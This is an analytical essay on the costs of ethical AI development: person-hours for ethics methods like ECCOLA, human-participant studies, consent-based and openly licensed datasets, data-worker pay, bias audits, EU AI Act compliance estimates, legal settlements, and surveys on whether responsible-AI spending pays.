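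Near the end of the voice-recognition project, a search for savings led to cuts in ethics-only tasks. The client had asked for ethical software but turned out to consider ethics secondary. Kemell and Vakkuri conclude that ethics had never fully become part of the team's normal work, and that its expected benefits no longer seemed worth the expense.

By then the project had already spent 42 person-hours on set-up. Four people had attended the one-hour decision meeting, twelve the training and eight the kickoff. Cutting the ethics work could save only the hours that remained. Kemell and Vakkuri don't report how many hours the cuts saved or whether they made the software worse, and the team may already have settled the main ethical questions. Still, the project fell short of the client's original request.

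In an earlier trial, Vakkuri and colleagues required student teams to use a method from business ethics. The method prompted useful discussions, but the students quickly lost interest once it was no longer compulsory. The two cases suggest that ethics tasks are at risk of being skipped when nobody has to complete them before delivery.

### Adding up the hours

The education project has the most usable records. Three ethics experts, four developers and six potential users attended its 1.5-hour training workshop, which took 13 × 1.5 = 19.5 person-hours. One expert and the four developers attended the 2.5-hour kickoff, which took another 5 × 2.5 = 12.5. Of the 32 person-hours in total, the developers contributed 16, the users 9 and the experts 7.

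The time spent in weekly meetings depends on how long the project lasted, which Kemell and Vakkuri don't state. About nine weeks is a reasonable assumption, because the 171 software projects in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) had a median length of 61 days. Each meeting lasted an hour and involved the expert and one to four developers, so nine meetings would take 18 to 45 person-hours, bringing the total to 50 to 77 person-hours.

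Developers would account for 25 to 52 of those hours. If all four worked 40 hours a week, that would be about 2% to 4% of their working time. In a six-month project, the meetings would take 52 to 130 person-hours, and set-up would still take 32 hours.

This estimate leaves out the meeting at which managers, developers and the expert decided to include ethics. If six people attended, it took another 6 person-hours. The estimate also excludes the experts' preparation, the documents, the final report and any changes the developers made to the product as a result of their discussions.

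The largest unknown is probably the time developers spent on the cards. Vakkuri and colleagues found that a blockchain project team testing an early version of ECCOLA used an average of six cards per iteration. If the four developers in the education project also discussed six cards in each of four sprints, this would take 16 person-hours at ten minutes a card, or 96 at an hour a card, which is more than all the meetings in the estimate. The recorded hours are therefore a minimum for the time that ethics added to this project, and the true figure could easily be twice as high.

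AI coding tools may make these hours a larger share of a project's time. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (2026) reports 35.2 hours of work on a project that it estimates would have taken professionals 329 hours without AI. The education project's 32 hours of set-up would equal about 10% of the 329 hours and 91% of the 35.2. This compares a single project with an estimate, and AI can also shorten some ethics tasks, such as writing documents. But it does not shorten a 1.5-hour workshop with six potential users, and a manager who sees coding time fall sharply may start to regard such a workshop as a long delay.

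### Why the set-up costs recur

A company that has paid to set up ethics work for one product often has to pay again for the next, partly because different products raise different issues. A team building a voice-recognition system might need to check whether it understands regional accents and who can listen to the recordings. Neither question would help a team whose software predicts how well pupils will do in school. Antikainen and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in a product, including specialists in compliance and corporate risk, should distribute 21 tokens among the ECCOLA cards to show which issues matter most. These stakeholders would repeat the exercise when something important changed, such as the law.

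Teams also have to choose a framework. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study of how to interest reluctant developers in responsible AI, lists an impact-assessment template from Microsoft, another that researchers designed with compliance experts, a template for societal impacts, two sets of tools for imagining harms, and a standard form for documenting datasets. These overlap, and there is no common standard for choosing among them, so somebody has to read several, pick one and adapt it to the product.

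The blockchain project's developer found no ethical framework for blockchain and had to adapt ones written for AI, which took repeated discussions with the expert. The education project could use ECCOLA as it was, and its work went according to plan. Yet Kemell and Vakkuri judged that the education project used more resources overall, because more people took part. The two cases therefore don't establish how much time a suitable framework saves.

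Each project also needed an outside expert. Vakkuri and colleagues had argued earlier that developers have to write ethics into the software's requirements, so hiring an expert is not enough. If they are right, the company pays for both the expert's time and the time developers spend learning from the expert.

Because the field is fragmented, every team spends these hours separately. If ten teams each held the education project's workshop and kickoff, they would spend 320 person-hours in total. If nine of them could reuse the first team's plan and skip the kickoff, they would save 112.5 of those hours. A company can reduce the repetition by agreeing on one set of principles and employing its own experts, but central coordination also takes staff time. According to *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024), the drug company AstraZeneca had about four full-time staff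 coordinating its AI governance in 2020 and 2021, apart from the roughly 2,000 person-hours that went into an audit.

Some repetition of ethics work across products is worthwhile, because a team that copied its list of risks from another product would save time but might miss an important risk in its own. Shared training, templates and experts can remove duplicated effort, but teams still need to think about each product and the people it affects.

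### Where the comparison with software quality fails

Kemell and Vakkuri compare ethics with quality because companies once neglected quality too, and began treating it as a normal part of development only after costly failures. Both also require developers to work with people outside their team. If the comparison holds, ethics should become cheaper as companies develop routines for it.

Part of the comparison rests on the belief that problems are cheaper to fix early. The AstraZeneca study cites an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix if a company finds it in testing instead of in design. Menzies and colleagues checked this belief against their 171 projects and found that later fixes did not consistently take longer. Errors that arose before development began took a median of 10 minutes to fix when teams caught them in design inspection and 11 minutes when they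 caught them in system testing. Menzies and colleagues also traced nearly every citation for the belief to a 1981 textbook and related works.

However, their data stop at system testing, so they exclude errors that customers find after release. All the projects also used a disciplined development process from the employer of two of the researchers, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation. Replacing training data that a company collected without consent is a much larger job than correcting a comment in the code. Early ethics work may well save money, but evidence about ordinary bugs can't establish how much.

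Ethics work has no clear test for when it is finished, unlike a bug fix, which is usually done when the program does what the specification requires. Vakkuri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a benchmark for when a system is "sufficiently ethical", and they designed ECCOLA to raise questions without supplying answers. A manager can therefore always ask for another review or decide that the last one was enough, which makes ethics work hard to budget for and easy to cut.

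The comparison is weakest when the problem is a system's purpose. A facial-recognition system that correctly identifies everyone in a crowd would pass every quality test, and Kemell and Vakkuri note that many people would accept its use in airport security. The same software would be equally accurate if used for mass surveillance, but most people who object to that use would object just as much if the software made fewer mistakes.

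Suppose six managers meet for two hours and decide not to sell an AI system to a government that wants to track protesters. Prevention and appraisal costs are small, since the meeting takes only 12 person-hours, but the company also gives up the whole profit from the contract. A record of working time would show almost none of the total cost. Companies that rank their ethics work by hours spent could therefore undervalue their most important and expensive decisions.

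### The cost of research with human participants

A team can learn a good deal from a workshop with six potential users, but not whether thousands of people will come to trust a chatbot too much. That takes a study with human participants, which usually needs ethical approval, recruitment, supervision and weeks of data collection. An automated test, by contrast, runs a fixed set of questions through a model and scores the answers. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) gives this difference in cost and speed as one reason automated tests dominate.

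Bo and colleagues asked 93 survey respondents how often they studied people, how useful they thought such research would be, and what prevented them from doing more of it. The respondents also compared methods for investigating four risks: the loss of programming skills, the decline of smaller languages, biased decisions and human extinction. In 17 interviews, researchers described their experiences in more detail. Respondents in every field wanted to do more research with people than they did.

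Researchers rated lack of time at 2.6 on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a large effect), lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of access to participants at 1.8. Uncertainty about how to conduct the studies averaged 1.6 overall, but 1.9 among technical researchers and 0.87 among sociotechnical researchers. Training would therefore help some researchers more than others, while shortages of time and money affected all the groups about equally.

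One interviewee lost a grant and abandoned a fully planned study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost an estimated $300,000. Another said computational work cost under $1,000 per paper. These figures exaggerate the usual difference in cost between research with people and computational work, since the abandoned study involved neuroscience and the cheap papers could use models and tests that others had paid to build. Two other interviewees said their laboratories gave them enough money for research with people.

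Concern about whether journals and conferences would accept the work scored only 1.0 in the survey. But that question did not cover speed, which several interviewees considered important. One described a colleague who ran large studies with people and wanted to return to automated tests, where "you can spend a few months and get a good result". Another said that field research, which depends on partnerships with outside organisations, might take ten times as long for a smaller study.

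Only 7 of the 93 respondents worked in industry, so the survey is better evidence of the constraints on academics than of those on companies, which have more money and millions of users to study. But companies have other difficulties, and interviewees reported that many lack the formal ethics review that universities require before an experiment on people.

Technical safety researchers face the same costs when they run human uplift trials. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published an account of a trial in which the research group Active Site split 153 novices into two groups, one with access to AI and one with only the internet. Both groups spent eight weeks attempting basic molecular biology lab tasks. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and occupied four people for more than a year. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is over 7,000 person-hours, roughly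 a hundred times the meeting time in the education project.

According to the account, a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a trial, is nevertheless a bigger obstacle than money. Automated tests can also be expensive to create, and the account gives estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology tests. Running an existing test on another model costs little, but newer models often become too capable for it within months. Funders have paid the high price of research with people when they considered a safety risk serious enough, so that price is a poor explanation for a gap between safety and social-impact work.

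Spending more does not easily make a study faster. Companies typically plan to release a model within a few days to a few weeks of finishing its training, and four new frontier models appeared while the Active Site trial was under way. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, which had a median of 110 participants. The interviewees warned that a developer may update a model during a study, so that later participants use a different system from earlier ones. Researchers can avoid this by keeping access to a fixed version, but their results may then apply to a model that few people still use.

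Sharing the cost is easier, since most of the cost of the Active Site trial was fixed and testing another model on the same participants would have added little. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* proposes shared platforms for such studies, along with AI models that imitate human participants. Imitations would be quick and cheap, but Bo and colleagues argue that they may miss the harm that researchers set out to measure. Researchers would still have to study real people to learn when the imitations were accurate.

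METR suggests running detailed trials about twice a year and automated tests for the releases in between, but only for models whose safeguards the developer can still tighten after release. A similar schedule could work for social-impact research on products that a company can correct quickly, but it would do less for job applicants whom a biased model rejected while the study was still recruiting participants.

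## Cost estimates for data, pay, audits and legal compliance

A few organisations have published the costs of ethical inputs in money instead of hours. The amounts range from about $2,000 for a basic bias audit to billions of dollars for paying people to write a model's training text. The smaller figures are mostly prices charged or paid, while the largest are estimates that depend heavily on their assumptions.

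### Photographs taken with consent

Sony AI, a research arm of Sony, has published unusually detailed costs for ethically collected data. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Developers can use it to test whether software that recognises faces or bodies works equally well for different groups.

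Most collections used for such tests consist of pictures that researchers copied from the internet without asking the people in them. Sony instead hired three data vendors to recruit participants. They all signed a consent form designed to satisfy European data protection law, and could later withdraw and keep their payment. Participants reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and annotators marked the outlines of faces and bodies. Software painted over bystanders and number plates, and staff then checked every image by hand.

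Sony collected 28,703 images for nearly $308,500, an average of $10.75 each. It spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. Together, these costs come to about $74 per image in the published collection.

Part of the difference between $10.75 and $74 is the cost of images Sony rejected. It excluded 6,868 images for poor quality or for breaking the project's rules, and another 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. At the average price, the images with faulty forms alone cost about $63,000. Sony also removed 3,848 images because it suspected the sender was not the person in the picture. Xiang and colleagues think fair pay may have encouraged this fraud. Vendors paid more for hard-to-recruit groups, such as older people, which gave others a reason to send in photographs of strangers.

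The published total leaves out the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and project managers who worked on FHIBE at least part-time at some point over two to three years. If they spent an average of a tenth of their time on it for two years, and a full-time employee cost $150,000 a year, their work would add $750,000 and roughly double the total. The share of time and the annual cost are both assumptions, and a project this complicated may well have taken more of their time.

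It is also hard to tell how much of the expense came from consent. Xiang and colleagues mention GeoDE, an image collection without human subjects, which cost $1.08 an image, excluding researchers' time. But FHIBE has far more detailed labels than most collections, and these would have cost money even if Sony had copied the pictures from the internet.

The labels can save money later. Face-verification models were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, and the labels helped Xiang and colleagues trace this to greater variety in hairstyles. A developer could work on how the model handles different hairstyles instead of paying to collect more women's faces.

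FHIBE is a test set, so many developers can share one small collection of images. Training a model takes far more data. At $10.75 each, a million images would cost $10.75 million before any checks. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that collecting training data this way needs further research.

### Text with open licences

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of text for *The Common Pile v0.1*, all of it either in the public domain or licensed for anyone to use, change and share. The text came from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code.

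Much of the labour went into deciding which licences to trust, because people often repost copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant. *The Common Pile v0.1*, a post by EleutherAI, a research group involved in the project, explains that automatic tools for identifying licences were too unreliable for most material other than code. The team therefore checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand. It also selected more than 2,000 YouTube channels and transcribed over 470,000 hours of video from them. It left out some large sources because it could not be confident that the copyright holders had chosen the licences.

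Kandpal and colleagues name the Mozilla Foundation and the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures as funders, but they give no total cost in their main text. The paper has 27 authors, so labour was probably a large part of the cost.

A developer that uses only such text may also end up with a weaker model. To test this, the team trained two models called Comma, each with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One was trained on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on two trillion. The one-trillion-token model beat older models of the same size and amount of training, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It did especially well at coding and worse on some tests of common sense, perhaps because the collection contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies.

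Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size, scored higher than both Comma models on most tests. It was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its advantage is weak evidence about the effect of licences. However, openly licensed text is harder to find in such quantities. To reach two trillion tokens, the Comma team repeated some sources up to 16 times.

Training identical models on different collections better isolates the effect of the data. When Kandpal and colleagues did this with small models, FineWeb, a collection of unlicensed web text, gave the best results on most tests, while the Common Pile text scored highest on two tests of academic knowledge. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), an outside comparison, also found that Comma's training data trailed the best web collections. But MixtureVitae, another permissively licensed collection, came close to one of them on average, mostly because of two tests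 that seem to reward text resembling instructions. Licence status alone therefore did not predict performance. At this scale, the licensing restriction seems to reduce performance modestly, and better data selection could narrow the gap. The leading commercial models are far larger, however, and the restriction might reduce their performance more.

An open licence is weaker evidence of consent than a signed form, because the author may never have considered AI training when choosing it. It may also be of little use in court. Weinberg (2025), in *Do Open Datasets Matter*, worries that people will take "openly licensed training dataset" to mean that the model has no copyright problems. If American courts treat training as fair use, a developer there needs no licence, and paying to check licences helps it respect authors' wishes but adds little legal protection.

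### Paying writers and data workers

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, asked what it would cost to pay people to write a model's training text from scratch. Their formula is

cost = (number of words ÷ 1,800) × $3.85

where 1,800 is the number of words a person types in an hour at 30 words a minute, and $3.85 is the median hourly minimum wage across 167 countries. A trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion. For each of the 64 language models they studied, released between 2016 and 2024, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model. For three of the ten companies they examined, it would have cost more than a year's revenue.

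Kandpal and Raffel deliberately made the estimate low. It allows no time for thought or research, and it values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, although the 15th edition cost $32 million to produce before printing. But the formula estimates the cost of replacing existing text, which may differ from what its writers would charge to license it. Someone who wrote a blog post for pleasure might license it for a few cents, or refuse at any price. The estimate is therefore a better measure of the labour developers have received for free than of what they would pay for consent.

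Data workers, who label images, rate a model's answers and sort through violent or sexual material, are usually paid. Kandpal and Raffel cite public estimates that these workers earn about $1 to $50 an hour. Because this range is so wide, the cost of raising pay to a fair level depends almost entirely on where the workers are and what they do.

Sony told its vendors to pay participants at least the local minimum wage, and the people in the photographs received a median of 12 times that. The payments may still have been small, because most of the images came from countries where wages are low, and participants could save time by sending in old photographs. For example, if the minimum wage is $1 an hour, 12 times that rate for a 15-minute task is $3.

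Suppose a project's workers spend 100,000 hours labelling disturbing material for $2 an hour. Raising their pay to $5 would cost $300,000. Giving them two paid hours of counselling for every 40 hours of labelling would add $25,000 in wages at the new rate, plus the counsellors' fees. A developer that spends tens of millions of dollars on training a model could easily afford this, but a contractor competing on price might lose the work to a cheaper rival.

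Real projects rarely publish the figures needed for such a calculation. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 other image collections and found cost information for only one, whose creators paid each participant $20.

### The price of an independent audit

In 2020 pymetrics, a company that uses games to screen job applicants, agreed to pay Northeastern University $104,465 for an audit lasting about four months. Wilson explains in *Algorithm Audits* that the auditors examined the company's source code, documentation and sample data. They mainly checked whether the code correctly applied the four-fifths rule, an American guideline for spotting possible discrimination. Under this rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a model accepts 50% of men and 39% of women, the ratio is 0.78 and the model fails. The auditors also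 tried to defeat the check with malicious inputs and looked for ways that human error could undermine it.

The fee doesn't include the time pymetrics's own staff spent on the audit. Staff time can be considerable, and AstraZeneca's audit took about 2,000 person-hours. The contract also affected the audit's independence. Pymetrics could not edit the final report, but it had the right to see negative findings 30 days before publication, start fixing them and have the report mention the fixes. This encouraged repairs but also gave the company a chance to soften bad news.

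Checking the code could not establish what would happen to real applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications through pymetrics for 1,746 positions. It found adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate, against Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions. The two results can both be right, because a model that passes a test before launch may fail later if real applicants differ from the people in the test data. Catching this requires continued monitoring, which adds to the cost.

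Some audits are much cheaper. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. AI Audits USA sells these audits from about $1,500 to $2,000 for one tool. A seller's marketing page is weak evidence of market prices, but a low price is plausible because the law mainly requires a comparison of selection rates. The law doesn't require employers to stop using a tool with poor results.

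DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says employers may face stricter enforcement and penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. At that rate, two days without a required audit could cost more than a basic audit.

Price is only one reason companies avoid audits. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 152 people with an interest in AI audits, 56 of whom had taken part in one. The auditors ranked cost and companies' unwillingness to be examined as their two biggest barriers. Several interviewees said that company lawyers preferred not to look for discrimination, because evidence of it could help someone sue. Most auditors had also recommended changes that companies never made, which suggests that fixing the problems an audit finds can cost much more than the audit itself.

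### The disputed cost of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" uses. Examples include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). When the law was still a draft, two think tanks drew very different conclusions about its cost from the same study.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) explains how the study worked. CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, had produced it with two consulting firms for the European Commission. It estimated that compliance would add 17% to the cost of a high-risk AI system if the company met none of the requirements already. The total cost therefore depends on three other quantities:

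total cost = I × h × g × 17%

where I is all investment in AI, h is the share that goes to high-risk systems, and g is the share of the compliance work that companies would not have done anyway. CEPS assumed that h was 10%. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%.

*AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written by Mueller for the Center for Data Innovation, gave a much higher estimate. Tech Monitor describes the center as part of a pro-industry American think tank. CEPS replied that the €31 billion figure probably came from applying the 17% compliance cost rate to all AI investment, as if every system were high-risk and no company already did any of the required work. If so, the figure implies total investment of about €182 billion. If only 10% of that investment went to high-risk systems, the cost would fall to €3.1 billion, and if companies also did half the required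 work already, it would fall to about €1.6 billion.

CEPS was defending its own study, but its objection is sound because the draft law did not apply the main requirements to every AI system. Mueller also counted sectors that make up more than a third of the non-financial economy, by value, as high-risk. CEPS pointed out that the law covers particular uses rather than whole sectors. In education, for instance, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. CEPS accepted that researchers could reasonably dispute its 10% assumption.

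The two sides also disagreed about small companies. Suppliers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product. CEPS estimated that one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one product, which is apparently the highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left the cost of quality management systems out of their assessment because most companies that make AI systems already had such procedures. A start-up with five employees is less likely to have them than a manufacturer of medical devices.

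The €31 billion figure was still in use after the draft stage, in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece written in 2024 or later for The Parliament Magazine. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE now estimates the cost at about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*.

Even a company with good accounts would struggle to isolate the cost of complying with the AI Act, because the Act overlaps with other laws. In a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) found that it interacts in complicated ways with EU rules on personal data, data sharing and cybersecurity. If one engineer writes a document that satisfies three laws, the company has no obvious way to divide the engineer's salary among them. Much of the work that the AI Act requires, such as testing accuracy and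 security, also serves ordinary product quality, so only part of the compliance cost is an ethics cost.

Nobody can compare the forecasts with the actual cost of full compliance, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 and that the resulting amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards before they had to comply.

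Because of the delay, a developer that hired compliance staff for the original deadline paid for work that slower rivals could postpone by at least 16 months. Other companies may now wait in the hope of another delay. But the amendments may make bias testing easier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Testers often need to know people's ethnicity, which European law treats as sensitive, so clearer permission could save them legal fees.

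### What different laws make companies pay for

Laws can require companies to spend on social-impact work, technical safety or both. The EU's high-risk rules cover both, while three American states have focused on severe risks from the most capable models.

| Law | Who has to comply | Main work required | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Mainly suppliers of systems for uses such as hiring, education and credit | Risk management, data checks, documentation, human oversight | Threats to health, safety and fundamental rights, including discrimination |
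| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Yearly independent bias audit with published results | Unequal selection by sex, race or ethnicity |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protections | Catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, incident reports | Severe risks |
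| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, incident reports, yearly independent audits from 2028 | Severe risks |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that unfairly rejected 100,000 job applicants would probably not meet this definition, however much they lost in wages. A frontier developer that spent only what the state laws required would therefore put its money into technical safety.

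The company that sells a hiring tool, or the employer that uses it, is more likely than the developer of the underlying AI model to have a legal duty to look for discrimination. This makes some sense because bias often depends on how a customer uses a model. But if many hiring tools rely on the same frontier model, its developer may be able to fix a shared fault more cheaply than all of its customers could.

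US federal policy has turned against some kinds of bias work since 2025. In April 2025, President Trump's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* made it a low priority for federal agencies to enforce disparate-impact liability, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it. In July, the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* required agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and it named diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology to avoid. The government's AI Action Plan, published the same month, proposed removing references to DEI from the main federal guide to managing AI risks.

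An executive order can't repeal an employment statute, so rejected applicants can still sue. But employers have less reason to fear a federal investigation, and companies that sell to the government may shift money from tests for discrimination to tests for political neutrality. If companies respond to penalties as economic theory predicts, state and federal policy together should widen the gap between spending on technical safety and spending on social-impact work.

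### What failures have cost

Withdrawn datasets are one of the clearer examples of what Kemell and Vakkuri would call nonconformance costs. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) says that the Pile, a collection of training text, drew criticism for including copyrighted books. It went offline, and the Common Pile replaced it. Xiang and colleagues examined 27 image collections and found that the creators had withdrawn seven. The creators typically gave no explicit reason, but the withdrawals came amid growing ethical criticism. Copies of withdrawn collections can keep circulating, so the creators may lose their work without ending the harm.

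Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* describes a settlement between the tutoring company iTutorGroup and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The commission had accused iTutorGroup of using software that rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The company agreed to pay $365,000.

A tester could have caught the problem very cheaply by submitting two applications that were identical except for the date of birth. The standard New York audit would have missed it because that audit doesn't cover age. An audit at pymetrics's price of $104,465 might have found it, but based on the settlement alone, the audit would pay for itself only if it reduced the chance of a $365,000 settlement by at least 29 percentage points. Few employers face a risk that high. Legal fees and bad publicity would strengthen the case for an audit, as would rejected applicants'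 losses if the company counted them.

A legal settlement can cost far more than compliance would have. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. The judge ruled in 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Buying the books for $30 each would have cost about $15 million.

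Asking the authors for permission might not have cost Anthropic less than the settlement. If each had wanted $3,000, the cost would have been the same, and some authors would have refused. The ruling also meant that Anthropic did not need their permission to train on books it had bought. The settlement is therefore good evidence that piracy was a bad financial decision, but it does little to show that getting consent would have saved money. Lists of settlements also leave out companies that took the same risk and were never sued, so they overstate the cost a manager should expect from taking it.

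## Surveys, experiments and market data on whether ethics pays

Ethics work can earn a company money by preventing lawsuits, winning customers or making a product more reliable. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from surveys of executives, who can roughly estimate what their companies spend but can't easily tell what the spending earned. Experiments provide stronger evidence, but on narrower questions, such as what reduces bias in a model and how much buyers say they would pay for ethical features.

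### What principles cost AI start-ups

For *Ethical AI Development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans asked AI start-ups whether their ethical principles had led them to do something costly. They received 225 replies between January and March 2021, a response rate of 6%, and analysed 160 companies. Of these, 93 (58%) had ethical AI principles. Because of those principles, 37 had turned down business, 33 had stopped using some of their training data and 10 had dismissed an employee.

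The published percentages are shares of all the start-ups, of which 23% turned down business. Among the 93 with principles, 40% turned down business and 35% dropped data. More than half of the companies with principles reported at least one of the three actions, so many of them acted on their principles. But the survey did not measure the size of the sacrifice, so a start-up that refused a $5,000 contract counts the same as one that refused $5 million. Bessen and colleagues also acknowledge that the companies might have taken some of these actions anyway.

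Start-ups that worked with other technology firms to get data were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles and 23 points more likely to have turned down business. Large technology firms may spread ethical norms to their partners, or they may prefer partners that already have them. Start-ups with experience of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, were 18 points more likely to have dropped training data, but the measure of GDPR experience included deleting data to comply with the law, so the two measures partly overlap.

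The survey predates ChatGPT, but the share of start-ups with principles seems to have changed little since. Impink (2024) presented a larger sample of 376 start-ups, 59% of which had principles. Only 8% of the companies he contacted replied, and those with principles may have been more willing to respond. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025) covers 414 people in AI development roles in 43 countries and finds that familiarity with ethics principles varied by role and region. It examines knowledge and practice but not budgets.

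### What larger companies report spending

Two recent surveys asked about money. Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey ran one together, and each published results. McKinsey's appeared in *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). IBM's research arm published the other, *The AI ethics trust engine*, in October 2025.

| | Stanford HAI and McKinsey | IBM Institute for Business Value |
|---|---|---|
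| Respondents | About 500 organisations, excluding China | 915 executives in 19 countries |
| What they reported | Dollars they expected to invest in responsible AI | Ethics spending as a share of AI spending |
| Main result | 41% of companies with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to invest $25 million or more | 7.0% in 2024, and an expected 8.6% in 2025 |
| Is technical safety included? | Yes, along with security | Yes, as robustness, value alignment and misuse |
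| Commercial interest | McKinsey sells advice on AI | IBM sells AI governance software and consulting |

A large company can invest more dollars than a small one but a smaller share of its revenue. About 80% of companies with revenue under $1 billion expected to invest less than $5 million. But a company with revenue of $500 million that invests $2 million spends 0.4% of its revenue, while one with revenue of $30 billion that invests $25 million spends about 0.08%.

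IBM's percentages have a clearer but small denominator, the AI budget. Respondents put AI at roughly 10% to 12% of their spending on information technology, so ethics spending equal to 7% of the AI budget is less than 1% of the technology budget. The share can also rise because a company cut its other AI spending. IBM Institute for Business Value emphasises that ethics spending in 2024 exceeded an earlier projection of 4.3%, but that projection came from a different survey, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the respondents.

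Neither survey separates social-impact work from technical safety, and both mainly cover companies that use AI, not the few that develop frontier models, so they can't show how a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic divides its budget.

The survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey roughly compares the attention that different risks receive. Respondents marked which risks they considered relevant and which they were actively reducing.

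| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively reducing |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% |
| Job displacement | 16% | 11% |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% |

The share of organisations working on fairness had fallen from 29% a year earlier, while the share working on cybersecurity had risen from 53%. This fits the theory that companies focus on harms to themselves and their customers. But a company that uses AI only to forecast demand for ice cream has good reason to worry more about accuracy than about discrimination. The figures are also shares of organisations, so a firm with one part-time fairness analyst counts as much as a firm with fifty.

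### Why big spenders report bigger profits

The IBM Institute for Business Value divided companies into quarters by the share of their AI budget that went to ethics. The top quarter spent at least 10% and the bottom quarter 5% or less. Over two years, the top quarter reported operating profit from AI that was 30% higher on average. The 30% is a relative difference between small percentages. For example, a 6.5% gain in operating profit from AI is 30% higher than a 5% gain.

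The executives estimated how much of their profit came from AI, and those who championed an ethics budget may overrate its results. Some questions also assumed success, such as IBM's about which benefits companies had "realized" from investing in AI ethics and how much various measures had improved because of it. Stanford HAI and McKinsey's survey allowed for neutral and negative answers, and 28% of respondents said responsible-AI policies had improved business outcomes such as revenue, 20% saw no significant effect and 16% said the policies had slowed their launches.

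IBM concedes in its report that ethics spending explains only a modest part of the benefit from AI, and that the link between the two most likely reflects how experienced a company is with AI. Experienced companies may earn more from AI and have more systems that need an ethics review. Causation can also run the other way, since a company with profitable AI products can afford an ethics team. Banks and insurers may spend more on AI ethics because regulators watch them closely, and may also have unusually profitable uses for AI.

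McKinsey reports that organisations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI were far more likely to credit AI with raising their operating earnings by more than 5%. McKinsey takes this as evidence that the investment is "not a tax on innovation". But company size could also explain the pattern. In the invented example below, half of large companies and a tenth of small ones gain from AI, whatever they spend on ethics.

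| | Large companies | Small companies | Share that gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend $25m or more on ethics | 60 (30 gain) | 10 (1 gains) | 31 of 70, or 44% |
| Spend less | 40 (20 gain) | 390 (39 gain) | 59 of 430, or 14% |

The big spenders are about three times as likely to gain, although their spending has no effect. Comparing large companies only with other large companies would remove the apparent effect in this example. In real data, researchers would also have to allow for industry, experience and the quality of management, which is hard to measure.

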